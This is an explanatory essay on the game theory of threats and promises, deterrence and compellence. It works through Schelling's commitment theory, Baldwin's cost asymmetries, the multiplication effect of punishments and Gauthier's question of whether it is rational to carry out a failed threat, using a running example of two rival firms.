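# Threats and Promises, Deterrence and Compellence: How Conditional Commitments Work

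## Threats, promises, deterrence and compellence defined

In a conditional commitment, one party ties its own later action to what another party does first. Criminal penalties, ransom notes, strike ballots, rewards for lost dogs and the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War all work this way. In each case, one party tries to influence another's choice by changing the consequences of that choice.

A threat attaches a harm to the choice the speaker does not want, and a promise attaches a benefit to the choice the speaker wants. These conditional commitments can aim at deterrence, which is trying to keep someone from starting an action, or at compellence, which is trying to make someone act or stop what they are already doing. Coercion is the general word for influence by threat, whether the aim is to deter or to compel. Brute force differs from all of these because it takes or blocks a thing directly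 and needs no decision from the other side.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he treated wage bargaining, kidnapping, traffic and nuclear strategy as instances of one problem, and complained that the scientific literature on deterrence could not compare with the literature on smog. He introduced the word "compellence" in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), as a counterpart to "deterrence" for the more active sort of threat. He called it the best he could do, since "coercion" already covered both kinds of threat, "intimidation" was too vague about the behaviour wanted, and the adjective from "compulsion", "compulsive", means something else.

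### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob run competing firms. Bob's share of the market is worth 60 to him, and Alice would gain 80 if he left the market. She can run a hostile advertising campaign that costs her 10 and costs Bob 100. The campaign damages his reputation as well as his sales, so it would cost him just as much even if he had already left. She can also offer to pay him to leave, and 65 would more than cover the loss of his market share. Both know all these figures and, for now, each cares only about their own total.

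If Bob has not yet entered the market, Alice wants to deter him, and the 80 is what she keeps as long as he stays out. If he is already selling, she wants to compel him to leave. A threat or a promise can serve either aim:

| | Keep Bob from entering (deterrence) | Make Bob leave (compellence) |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | "If you enter, I will run the campaign." | "Unless you leave, I will run the campaign." |
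| **Promise** | "If you stay out, I will pay you 65." | "If you leave, I will pay you 65." |

*National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), illustrates the same four combinations with North Korea. A government that wants North Korea to give up its nuclear program could threaten to cut off aid or strike power plants, or it could promise investment. It could use the same threats and promises to keep such a program from starting. Slantchev thinks that in practice threats suit deterrence and promises suit compellence. Using a promise to deter is the least familiar of the four combinations. His example is an American offer of economic aid to the Soviet Union for every year it did not attack Western Europe. The United States would have had to pay indefinitely, perhaps strengthening the army it feared.

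Schelling thought that a threat against something the target is already doing has some of the character of compellence. Telling Bob to stop selling could be described as telling him not to sell, which would make it deterrence, but it requires him to change his behaviour and raises the question of when he must do so. That question doesn't come up when he only has to keep staying out.

The payoffs are the same in both columns, so if compelling is harder than deterring, the reason must be something other than the payoffs, such as timing or who has to act first.

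### Why bare words fail

The standard way to analyse a sequence of moves like this is backward induction. One starts with the last decision, works out what that player would choose, and treats that choice as known when analysing the decision before it. In the compellent case, Alice makes the threat, Bob stays or leaves, and then Alice runs the campaign or does not.

| Bob | Alice | Alice's total | Bob's total |
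|---|---|---:|---:|
| stays | no campaign | 0 | 60 |
| stays | campaign | −10 | −40 |
| leaves | no campaign | 80 | 0 |
| leaves | campaign | 70 | −100 |

If Bob has stayed, the campaign can no longer get him to leave in time to matter. It would only lower Alice's payoff from 0 to −10, so she will not run it. She will not run it if he has left either, since that would lower her payoff from 80 to 70. Her announcement changes none of the payoffs in the table, so Bob can work out that she will not run the campaign whatever he does. He compares 60 for staying with 0 for leaving, and stays.

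In another pair of plans, Alice will run the campaign if Bob stays, and Bob, expecting this, leaves. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing plans alone. Bob would fall from 0 to −40 if he stayed, and Alice would gain nothing by changing her plan because she doesn't have to carry it out when Bob leaves. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because Alice would drop her plan if Bob stayed. A stricter requirement, called subgame perfection, is that every plan remain the best choice even at points the players never reach. In a game like this, one checks it by backward induction.

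The promise fails for the same reason. If Bob leaves and Alice pays him, she ends up with 15 and he ends up with 65. But once he has left, she could keep the money and have 80. Bob foresees this, expects 0 from leaving, and stays. Both are worse off as a result, because a deal at 65 would have made Alice better off by 15 and Bob by 5.

Shavell and Spier (2002) found in *Threats Without Binding Commitment* that a threat cannot extract a payment if the threatener cannot commit to carrying it out and doing so would be costly.

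### What binding changes

In Schelling's definition, a person making a threat asserts that he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred". He has no incentive to carry out the harm, either before the event or after it. He may still have a strong incentive to bind himself to carry it out, because he gains from the threat's influence on the other party rather than from fulfilling it.

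Suppose Alice leaves a deposit with a third party and forfeits it if Bob stays and she fails to run the campaign. With a deposit of 20, backing down would cost her 20 and running the campaign would cost her 10, so she would run it. Bob compares −40 for staying with 0 for leaving, and leaves. Alice gets her 80 and her deposit back without buying any advertising. Any deposit above 10 would work. To make her promise believable in the same way, she needs a deposit above 65, the amount she would save by breaking it. If the promise works, she has to pay that amount. Schelling used penalties of various sizes to make the general point that a commitment holds only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain.

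He also listed less formal devices. A threatener can stake a reputation, sign a contract with an outsider, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. These devices help only if the target learns of them in time. If Bob cannot be reached, or has already signed a lease he cannot escape, Alice's commitment cannot influence him and only binds her to the campaign.

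Who holds the commitment matters too. Schelling described a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, and the legal "right to be sued" as a power to make promises. Bob can hold Alice's promise of 65 because he will enforce it, but he would release her from her threat at once, so she needs the third party to hold it. That third party must not be open to persuasion, because once Bob has stayed, he and Alice would both like the campaign called off.

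On Schelling's account, players commit themselves by pruning the game tree, which means removing some of their own later options. *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions* (van Rooij and Franke, 2012) adopts this account and refers readers to *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats* (Klein and O'Flaherty, 1993) for the fuller formal treatment. On this approach, a strategic commitment must be credible, beneficial to the speaker, and efficacious, meaning that it gives the hearer enough reason to comply.

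Van Rooij and Franke reduce the requirements other than credibility to a comparison of outcomes. A threat is rational and effective when both parties prefer compliance without the punishment to defiance with it. Alice prefers 80 to −10 and Bob prefers 0 to −40, so her threat meets this condition. A promise is rational and effective when both parties prefer compliance with the reward to non-compliance without it. Alice prefers 15 to 0 and Bob prefers 65 to 60, so her promise meets this condition, as would a promise of any payment between 60 and 80.

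The threat can work even if the campaign would hurt Alice more than it hurts Bob. Schelling made this point against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who held a version of the opposite view. If Alice lost 200 from the campaign instead of 10, and had bound herself to it, Bob would still face a choice between −40 and 0 and would still leave. The harm to Alice affects whether she can bind herself and how much she loses if Bob misunderstands or makes a mistake, but it doesn't affect Bob's choice once he believes her.

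The weak point of the pruning picture is that saying one will not take an option does not remove it, as van Rooij and Franke acknowledge. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) remark that Klein and O'Flaherty take for granted the threatener's power to commit or the listeners' credulity, and propose anger as one possible source of that power.

In Dufwenberg and colleagues' game, the first player can share or grab. Sharing gives her 7 and the second player 13. If she grabs, the second player either accepts, leaving her 17 and himself 3, or punishes, leaving both with nothing. If both players care only about money, she grabs and he accepts, because 3 is more than 0. Dufwenberg and colleagues add frustration, which they measure as the gap between what a player expected and the best he can still get. A second player who expected 13 and can now get at most 3 has a frustration of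 10. His utility is his own money minus the product of his sensitivity to anger (θ), his frustration and the other player's money. Accepting is therefore worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, and punishing is worth 0. He punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018.

A spoken threat can matter here because it can change what he expects. If she believes the threat, and he believes that she does, he expects her to share, and a grab will then make him angry enough to punish her. In a laboratory experiment that let the second player send free-form messages, threats shifted beliefs, increased costly punishment and deterred grabbing. Anger does not make every threat believable in this theory, because a player who expected the grab all along feels no frustration and accepts it. But the theory does show how much the conclusion about Alice's words alone depends on assuming that she cares only about money.

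### Threats, warnings and first moves

In everyday speech, people also use "threat" when the speaker would do the harm anyway. In a modified version of the example, the campaign wins Alice customers from Bob, for a net gain of 5, while he is in the market, but wastes money once he has left. She will now run it if he stays, whether or not she has said so. Schelling suggested calling a statement of this kind of intention a warning. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is normally a threat.

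A warning can still change behaviour if Bob did not know Alice's figures, and she may have trouble proving them. It does not, however, change what she has reason to do. Schelling noticed that this splits the making of a threat into two acts. When Alice lodges her deposit she alters her own incentives, and when she afterwards tells Bob about it she is, in effect, warning him. (Where exactly the line falls between a threat and an ordinary announcement or offer is a matter of dispute, which turns on the baseline one measures harm from.)

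A threat also differs from an unconditional first move. In Schelling's terms, a threat fixes a course of reaction, while an unconditional move fixes a course of action. Slantchev illustrates such a move with a crisis in which two sides each choose whether to escalate. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, and if neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium he considers most reasonable, each side escalates with a probability of one fifth and can expect −0.2 on average. If one side visibly burns the bridge behind it, so that it cannot back down, its opponent will lose 5 by escalating but only 1 by giving way. The opponent therefore gives way, and the side that burned its bridge gains 1. That side has made no threat in the strict sense, because it will escalate whatever the other side does.

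Alice gains nothing from unconditional moves. There are four rules she could bind herself to, and only one of them gets Bob to go:

| Alice's rule | Bob's total if he stays | Bob's total if he leaves | Bob's choice | Alice's total |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Never run the campaign | 60 | 0 | stays | 0 |
| Always run it | −40 | −100 | stays | −10 |
| Run it only if he stays | −40 | 0 | leaves | 80 |
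| Run it only if he leaves | 60 | −100 | stays | 0 |

If Alice will run the campaign whatever Bob does, it gives him no reason to leave, however much it hurts. Myerson (2018) states in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the chance of punishment after bad behaviour minus the chance of punishment after good behaviour. Let p be the chance that Alice runs the campaign if Bob stays, and q the chance that she runs it if he leaves. Staying is worth 60 − 100p to him and leaving is worth −100q, so he leaves only if p − q is greater than 0.6. Even if Alice is certain to run the campaign if he stays, Bob will stay if there is a 50 percent chance that she will also run it if he leaves.

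A threat can be conditional without stating its condition. In *Is that a threat?*, a paper on speech act theory, Schiller distinguishes conditional, categorical and covert threats, and argues that all three have an underlying conditional structure. For example, "I am going to ruin you" works as a threat only if the listener can tell what would prevent the ruin.

### One tactic under two names

Since a working threat has to say what happens after compliance as well as after defiance, it already has something of a promise in it. Schelling tried to define the promise more sharply and found that the obvious definitions did not hold up. One might say that a promise is a commitment the other party welcomes. He constructed a game that makes trouble for this, in which Column chooses first and Row responds:

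| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row responds with i** | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 4, Column 4 |
| **Row responds with ii** | Row 1, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 0 |

Without any commitments, Column chooses I. Row's best response is then i, and Column gets 5. Row would prefer Column to choose II, and might threaten to respond to I with ii, which would cut Column's payoff from 5 to 1. But the threat wouldn't work alone, because if Column chose II, Row would respond with ii to get 5 instead of 4, leaving Column with 0. So Row must also promise to respond to II with i. Column then gets 4 by complying and 1 by refusing, so it complies.

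Once the threat is in place, Column benefits from the promise because it gives him 4 instead of nothing. But if Row had been unable to promise, the threat would have been pointless and Column would have kept his 5. Column would therefore have been better off refusing the promise in advance, if he could have.

Schelling's second attempt defined a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as he chooses. That fits Alice's contract to pay 65, but not an irrevocable act that achieves the same result, because it leaves nothing to enforce or release. He concluded that threat and promise are best taken as "names for different aspects of the same tactic" of selective and conditional self-commitment. In simple cases, one can still tell them apart by whether the consequence serves the other party's interest. With more than two options, a commitment tends to combine the two.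 For example, Alice might bind herself to pay Bob 10 if he leaves and to run the campaign if he stays. Bob would take the 10, although without the threat it would not be enough to make him give up a business worth 60 to him.

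## Why a successful threat costs nothing and a successful promise must be paid

When Alice's threat works, she gains 80 without buying any advertising, but when her promise works, she owes Bob 65. Threats and promises may be aspects of one tactic, but as Schelling put it, a promise costs something when it succeeds, whereas "a threat is costly when it fails".

From here on, let q be the probability that the target complies, c the cost to the threatener of carrying out the threat, and r the cost of paying the reward. Someone who always keeps her word pays c only if the target defies her, so a threat costs her (1 − q)c on average. She pays r only if the target accepts her offer, so a promise costs her qr on average. For Alice, c is 10 and r is 65:

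| Chance that Bob complies (q) | Average cost of the threat | Average cost of the promise |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 9.50 | 3.25 |
| 13.3% | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 32.50 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 58.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 65.00 |

The two costs are equal when q is c/(c + r), here 10/75, or about 13 percent. The threat costs less when q is above that figure, and the promise costs less when q is below it. Bob's departure is worth 80 to Alice either way, so at any given q she does better with the method that costs less.

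A threat can also leave her worse off than saying nothing if he is unlikely to comply. After costs, the threat brings her 90q − 10 on average, which is a loss if q is below one in nine. The promise brings her 15q on average, which is never a loss because she pays nothing if he refuses.

### Oversized promises and oversized threats

So far we have treated q as fixed, but it depends partly on how much Alice threatens or offers. Bob will leave for any payment above 60. If she offers 79 to be safe, he leaves just as he would have for 61, and she has wasted 18. If she threatens a campaign that would cost him 1,000 instead of 100, he also leaves, but the larger threat costs her nothing extra because she never runs the campaign.

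Schelling imagined threatening to blow up both himself and the other party when threatening some discomfort would have been enough. If the other party complies, the excess does no harm. A man who has only a grenade but would prefer tear gas could threaten only a small chance of setting the grenade off, but he has no pressing need to.

The need to scale down a commitment is clearer with promises than with threats. Suppose Alice can offer Bob only a warehouse worth 100 to each of them. Offering him a 65 percent chance of getting it would lower her average cost from 100 to 65. Schelling pointed out that lotteries make indivisible things divisible, as when a state drafts some men by lot for long service instead of drafting everyone for a short time.

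The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that larger threats and promises are more likely to succeed. The threatener is therefore less likely to have to carry out a larger threat, while the promiser is more likely to have to deliver a larger reward. Someone who is unsure of the odds of success will therefore tend to make larger threats and smaller promises.

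Baldwin used the same reasoning to explain who relies on threats and who relies on promises. Governments can enforce laws with threats because most people obey, and punishing the few who don't costs much less than rewarding everyone who does. Deterrence is similar, because the target usually has to refrain from only one act, which it probably wouldn't have done anyway. Deterrent threats therefore seldom need carrying out, which is partly why threats suit deterrence. Where compliance is unlikely, as Baldwin thought it often was between hostile states, the cost argument favours promises. He noted that this contradicts the usual view that rewards suit orderly societies but are naive in international politics.

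Baldwin also expected this difference between threats and promises to mislead observers. People see a threat carried out only when it has failed, but they see a reward paid only when the promise has worked. The threats behind the law are therefore hard to see in a law-abiding country, while failed threats are conspicuous in international politics. He concluded that observers probably underestimate the role of threats, relative to promises, within states and overestimate it between them.

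He offered these ideas as hypotheses to test and assumed that making a threat bigger does not make it less believable. His related papers *Thinking about threats* and *The costs of power* appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* the same year. The journal's *Editorial Notes* (1971) remarked that students of social power had given relatively little attention to the costs of exercising influence.

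### The fractional threat

A threat larger than necessary is harmless only if it works. Schelling listed several reasons a threat might fail however frightening it is. The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, or the message may not get through. The target may already have committed himself to defying it, or may be unable to comply. In each case the threatener has bound herself to do something that hurts both sides, and she will wish she had threatened less.

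He analysed the problem with a simple game, in which the target chooses first and the threatener then punishes him or lets the matter drop:

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Target complies, no punishment | 1 | 0 |
| Target defies, no punishment | 0 | 1 |
| Target defies, punishment | −Y | −X |

The 0s and 1s only set the units. The threatener's unit is her gain if the target complies instead of defying her, and the target's unit is his gain if he defies her and goes unpunished. X and Y are positive. X is how much worse off the target is if he is punished than if he complies, and Y is how much the threatener loses by punishing him.

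Instead of promising certain punishment, the threatener can commit herself to punish defiance with probability π. Schelling called this a fractional threat. A target who defies her then gets 1 with probability 1 − π and −X with probability π. He gets 0 if he complies, so the threat gives him enough reason to comply if

(1 − π) − πX < 0, which means π > 1/(1 + X).

Now let P be the probability that the threat fails for one of the reasons above, however large it is. With probability 1 − P the threat works and the threatener gets 1. With probability P it fails, and she then loses πY on average. She does better than by making no threat if

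(1 − P) − PπY > 0, which means π < (1 − P)/(PY).

Suppose X is 4, Y is 10 and P is 0.2. The threat then has to carry more than a 20 percent chance of punishment to move the target, and less than a 40 percent chance to be worth making:

| Chance of punishment (π) | Target's average payoff from defiance | Threatener's average payoff |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (no threat) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | −1.5 |
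| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −1.2 |

A certain threat is worth −1.2 to her, so she would do better to say nothing. A threat with a 25 percent chance of punishment also influences him and is worth 0.3. The threat with a 15 percent chance is the worst in the table because it is too weak to influence him but still commits her to a risk of punishing him. Her best choice is a π just above 0.2, where the value approaches 0.4.

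With these values of X and Y, a threat that is certain to be carried out if it fails is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 11. A fractional threat, which would be carried out only with some probability, can be worth making as long as the chance of failure is below 1 in 3. Above that, no threat is worth making.

Alice has less use for fractional threats. In her case X is 40/60, or about 0.67, so she needs a chance of punishment above 60 percent, the same figure as in Myerson's comparison of punishment after bad and good behaviour. But Y is only 10/80, or 0.125, because the campaign would hurt her so little compared with what she stands to gain. Even a threat of certain punishment is worth making unless its chance of failure is above eight in nine. Fractional threats are most useful to people whose only available punishment would be a disaster for themselves.

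The threatener can also shrink the punishment itself. If the punishment is a fine or a prison term that both parties would suffer, π can stand for the share of the maximum that she threatens, and the calculation is the same. She needs the lottery when the punishment comes in only one size, as with the grenade. The lottery lowers both parties' expected losses in the same proportion, whereas a smaller punishment might reduce one party's loss proportionally more than the other's.

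Schelling admitted that treating P as independent of the size of the threat was a special assumption. It fits a world with two kinds of burglar, those who steal for money and respond to the threat, and those who steal for fun and don't respond to any available penalty. If burglars differ by degree, a higher chance of punishment deters more of them.

Schelling's advice to threaten less and Baldwin's account of why people threaten more also diverge here. In the example, if raising π from 0.25 to 0.5 cut the chance of failure from 20 to 10 percent, the bigger threat would be worth 0.4, up from 0.3. If the chance of failure fell only to 15 percent, the bigger threat would be worth 0.1. So a threatener has a reason to increase the penalty if she doubts that it is large enough, but to reduce it if she doubts that the target can hear her or is able to comply.

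Committing to a probability of carrying out a threat is difficult in practice. A person who says she may carry it out admits that the decision is still hers, and the target can guess that she will decide against it. Schelling answered that the chance must come from something she does not fully control.

He saw limited war between nuclear powers as raising the risk of general war through accident, panic or misunderstanding, whatever either government intends. If a government threatens certain general war and the enemy goes ahead, it must either fight that war or lose its credibility. If it threatens a one-in-twenty risk instead, both sides still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of escaping general war.

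### One punishment, many targets

When a threat works, the threatener doesn't have to carry it out, so he still has the means to make it again. *Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) gives the example of a criminal who threatens to destroy a painting unless its owner pays him $90. The painting is worth $100 to her, so she pays. The next day he returns with the same threat and she pays again, which means she has spent $180 to protect something worth $100. If he had instead used a $100 reward to get something from her, he could not have offered the same money again, because she would have it after the first day.

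The owner pays twice only if she fails to foresee the second visit. If she had foreseen it, she would have done better to let him destroy the painting on the first day. A target who expects further demands must consider whether she can trust the threatener, as well as how much complying will cost. With many targets, however, punishing one can persuade others to comply, even if everyone looks ahead.

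In Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's most extreme example, a dictator with a single bullet rules six billion people. Each values his life at 1,000, and the dictator demands an effort that costs each of them 999. Everyone obeys, although the bullet could kill only one of them.

Suppose Alice has five rivals, each with a business worth 60, and enough money for one campaign, which would cost its target 100. She announces a fixed order, with Bob first and Carol second, and commits to running the campaign against the first rival in that order who stays in the market. Bob leaves, just as he did when he was her only rival. Carol can predict this, so she knows she will be the target if she stays, and she leaves too. The same reasoning applies to each of the others, so all five leave and Alice still has her campaign money. Buying them out would have cost her more than 300.

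Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest call this the multiplication effect. If each of n targets loses C by complying, a single punishment of C can make them all comply, whereas rewards have to add up to nC. They prove this for two targets and then extend the proof to any number. The difference arises only because a threatener still has the punishment after a target complies, while a promiser has to give the reward away. It doesn't require anyone to break a promise or make a false threat.

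Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest argue that contests do not show that rewards can be multiplied too. People competing for a $100 prize may together put in effort that costs them more than $100, but a contest to avoid a penalty would work the same way, so this has nothing to do with the difference between rewards and punishments. They add that competitors spend too much in some contests but much less in others, and on average the total does not exceed the prize.

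The effect depends on the targets being unable to act together. If Alice's five rivals can make a binding agreement to stay and share the damage, they lose 100 in total, or 20 each, and keep an average of 40 each. To drive them out, she would have to threaten more than 300 in total damage, the same amount she would have needed for rewards.

Even without an agreement, the order of punishment matters. Suppose Alice will pick her victim at random from those who stay. If all five stay, each has a one-in-five chance of losing 100, or 20 on average, and none has a reason to leave alone. But if the other four leave, the fifth faces certain punishment and will leave too. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the rivals expect of one another.

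Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest find the same pair of equilibria when everyone who disobeys shares one punishment equally. They also examine a rule of collective responsibility, under which the whole group shares a fixed punishment whenever anyone disobeys. This rule removes the multiplication effect, because a rival who stays while the other four leave would bear only 20 of the 100 and keep a business worth 60.

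The same reasoning can explain riots. A small police force can control a large crowd as long as nobody wants to throw the first stone, because the police can concentrate on whoever does. Once enough people have started rioting, almost all of them are safe from arrest, and the police struggle to restore order. Curfews make it harder for people to coordinate, and a right of association makes it easier.

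The dictator's position is also fragile because one person who defies him despite the threat will use up the bullet. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest 2017) allows for such people. If 10 people in a population of 100 will disobey regardless, the dictator needs 11 punishments, 10 for them and 1 to hold over everyone else. He would need 90 rewards, one for each person who complies. The advantage of threats is still large, but it depends on everyone knowing the order in which he will inspect and punish them, and on their being unable to coordinate.

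They apply the idea to prisons, where a few empty cells can help govern a country of 300 million people. They also cite the legal scholars Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, who use similar reasoning to explain why most defendants accept plea bargains even though prosecutors could take only a few of them to trial.

### What a successful threat still costs

A successful threat costs nothing to carry out because it never has to be carried out, but making it credible may still be expensive. Alice gets her deposit back, but she can't use the money in the meantime, and the dictator needs a bullet even if he never fires it. As Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out, a ruler with no budget for punishment cannot threaten anyone credibly, so universal obedience does not mean the budget was unnecessary.

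Slantchev distinguishes costs that a party incurs whatever the outcome from costs that it incurs only if it fails to carry out a threat or promise. Military preparations are at least partly of the first kind, because a government that mobilises its army has spent the money whether or not the opponent gives way.

These expenses can change the best size for a threat. If tear gas costs less than a grenade and is frightening enough, a threatener who has to buy and display the weapon should choose the tear gas. If grenades are cheaper, she has a reason to make the larger threat. Displaying a weapon can also have a disadvantage, because the evidence that convinces the target may help him defend himself. Schelling's example is a government that stations troops in a disputed area to prove that it will fight there, which also shows the enemy exactly where they are.

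Then there are accidents. A gun pointed at a burglar may go off before he can surrender, and a watchdog may bite a visitor who has no intention of trespassing. Schelling assumed that the chance of an accident rises with the chance of deliberate punishment. If the threatener would punish defiance with probability π, she punishes by accident with probability απ, where α is a number describing how accident-prone the threat is. Even if the target is sure to comply when he gets the chance, the threat is worth making only if

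(1 − απ) − απY > 0, which means π < 1/[α(1 + Y)].

If Y is again 10 and α is 0.1, a certain threat (π = 1) carries a 10 percent chance of accidental punishment and is worth −0.1, even though no target ever defies it. Reducing π to 0.25 raises the threat's value to 0.725.

Schelling left the lower limit on π at 1/(1 + X), which is right if the accident can happen only before the target chooses. If it can also happen after the target has complied, and hurts him just as much, compliance becomes less attractive and the lower limit rises to 1/[1 + (1 − α)X]. With X at 4, the limit rises from 20 to about 22 percent.

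Some threats work only by creating a risk of an accident. Schelling described a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun on him. The driver accelerates and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the car is going dangerously fast, so the driver must accept some danger before the threat can work. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver would never reach 60, and the hitchhiker would know it.

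Rulers make a similar mistake when they confuse the innocent with the guilty. Suppose all 1,000 people in a town obey a rule, but the inspector wrongly reports 5 percent of them. A ruler who uses penalties will then punish 50 innocent people. Mistakes also weaken the incentive to comply. In Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's model, if inspectors misreport 5 percent of those who comply and miss 5 percent of those who don't, a $100 penalty makes it worth spending at most $90 to comply.

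Baldwin added some less direct costs, including surveillance. A target who complies out of fear has no reason to keep complying when nobody is watching, so the threatener must pay to monitor him. A target who expects a reward has a motive to come forward with proof that he complied. Baldwin thought surveillance would still be needed, since the proof might be false, but he expected it to cost less.

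He also thought that threats make the target less willing to cooperate on other matters at the time, and less willing to cooperate on anything later, which he called the "scar effect". Rewards have a drawback too, because a person known for buying off opponents gives others a reason to become opponents.

Even a successful threat leaves the target worse off. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest consider someone who must be persuaded to make an effort that costs him $90. If the threat of a $100 penalty persuades him, he ends up $90 poorer, whereas the promise of a $100 reward would leave him $10 richer.

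If Alice makes a threat, she gains 80 and Bob loses 60, whereas if she makes a promise, she gains 15 and he gains 5. The combined gain is 20 in both cases, so the 65 she saves by threatening Bob instead of paying him comes entirely from him.

A threat can also succeed when the change it forces does more harm than good. Suppose Bob's departure is worth only 30 to Alice. She would not pay him the 60 or more he would want for leaving, but she could still drive him out with a threat. She would then gain 30 while he lost 60.

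If they can bargain freely and both know all the figures, Bob can avoid this by paying her 40 to leave him alone. Both prefer that to his departure, although he is still 40 poorer than if he had never met her. This follows from the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain without cost or concealment will reach the arrangement with the largest combined gain, regardless of who starts in the stronger position.

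In *Threats and Promises*, Eaton and Engers consider governments that try to influence environmental policy abroad, and conclude that either method can be efficient when everyone is fully informed. When the parties know too little about each other's costs and benefits, either method can be costly. If Alice overestimates Bob's business and demands 70 to leave him alone, he will close it, and 60 will be lost to gain 30. A promise can fail if she underestimates his business. In the original example, where his departure is worth 80 to her, she might offer him 55. He would refuse, and they would miss a deal that could have benefited both.

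### When rewards are better

One reason to use rewards, already implied by the break-even formula, is that few people are likely to comply. If a reward and a punishment cost the same to apply, the break-even point is 50 percent, so rewards are cheaper if fewer than half the people will comply, and punishments are cheaper if more than half will. The economist Donald Wittman proposed this as a rule for the law in 1984, according to Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest.

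One possible reason a ruler would accept so little compliance instead of increasing the penalty is that he may not know who ought to comply. Suppose an action benefits society by $100 and would cost one citizen $90 and another $110. Only the first citizen should do it. Either a $100 penalty for not acting or a $100 reward for acting would get that result, but the penalty would make the second citizen pay $100 for making the right decision, whereas with the reward that citizen would simply go without the $100.

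De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013), build a general account on cases like this. They start from a simple setting in which the law asks the same of everyone, everyone has about the same cost of complying, and the lawmaker knows that cost. Threats are better in this setting because the lawmaker can set the penalty high enough that everyone obeys and nobody has to apply it. Threats also avoid unintended changes in the distribution of wealth, since everyone bears the same burden.

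This setting differs from what they call a specification problem, in which the lawmaker does not know what to expect of each person. A law that penalised people for failing to compose good songs would punish almost everybody, and most of them could not have obeyed it. Copyright avoids the problem by rewarding those who turn out to be able to compose good songs.

The other departure is a singling-out problem, in which the lawmaker knows what he wants but needs much more from some people than from others. He might want land for a road from a few families, or soldiers from only some households. Threats would get him both, but they would leave those families poorer than their neighbours through no fault of their own, whereas payment would spread the burden.

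Tailoring the penalties to each person's costs does not make people who comply any better off. Suppose one person's effort costs $80 and another's costs $90. If the lawmaker threatens them with penalties of $81 and $91 instead of $100 each, and both comply, they are still $80 and $90 poorer, because neither would have paid the penalty in either case. Tailored rewards of $81 and $91 would leave each of them $1 better off than before.

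De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci think both problems become more common as people specialise, and that this explains why legal systems increasingly use rewards. Their examples include patents, volunteer armies and bonuses in employment contracts. Dari-Mattiacci has suggested a similar explanation for why Roman masters used punishments to make slaves do simple physical work, but rewards for complex tasks such as running a business.

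The legal scholar Brian Galle is critical of the trend, arguing that modern states use rewards too much, for political reasons. Both explanations could be true, since a government might have good reasons to reward inventors and bad ones to subsidise a favoured industry.

Rewards are also limited by what the promiser has or can raise. If she doesn't know how much each person must be paid to comply, she will overpay those who would have done it for less. A fine can take no more than the target owns.

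## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

If Bob stays in the market despite Alice's threat, she has to decide whether to spend 10 on a campaign that can no longer get him to leave. The formula for the average cost of a threat, (1 − q)c, holds only if she does. Suppose she has no deposit to lose and no reputation to protect. Philosophers disagree about whether her earlier intention to carry out the threat gives her any reason to do so.

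On the orthodox view, a rational person does whatever has the best consequences from now on, so she has no reason to carry out a failed threat if doing so would now have only bad consequences. The philosopher David Gauthier argued against this view from 1975 onwards. In 1984 he defended the rationality of carrying out failed threats, even in nuclear deterrence, but he retracted that defense in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). There he held that it can be rational to keep a promise that has worked, but that it is normally irrational to carry out a threat that has failed.

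### The harvest and the lane

Gauthier adapts his first game from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and her neighbour's a week after that. Each does better if they bring in both harvests together than if they work alone. The neighbour will help her if he expects her to help him in return. But she is indifferent to him, and she is selling her farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so her reputation no longer matters to her. Once he has helped her, she would only lose by helping him. If she considers only consequences, she won't help him, and he knows this, so each harvests alone.

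She would do better if she could convince her neighbour with a promise to help. (Gauthier calls it an "assurance", to leave aside the moral duties that go with promising.) Gauthier assumes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and that she is a poor liar, so she has to mean what she promises. She can't mean it unless she expects to help, and she can't expect that if she considers herself rational and knows she will have sufficient reason not to. On the orthodox view, she therefore misses out on a bargain that would leave her better off even after she had done her share.

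Gauthier responds by applying the test of rationality to ways of deliberating instead of single acts. He considers a way of deliberating rational if using it makes a person's life go best, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads her to return help can sincerely promise to do so, and so she gets the help.

He doesn't think that every commitment binds. Someone should break a promise to meet a friend tomorrow if she made it forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. But a rule that people need keep only the commitments it was rational to make would release them from too many. Under that rule, a buyer who offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 could take the object and refuse to pay, because her offer was a mistake. A seller who knew that she reasoned like this would not deal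 with her at all.

The test Gauthier settles on compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. A person should keep her word if doing so leaves her at least as well off as if she had never given it. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is best from then on. The farmer passes this test, and so does the buyer as long as the object is worth $100 to her.

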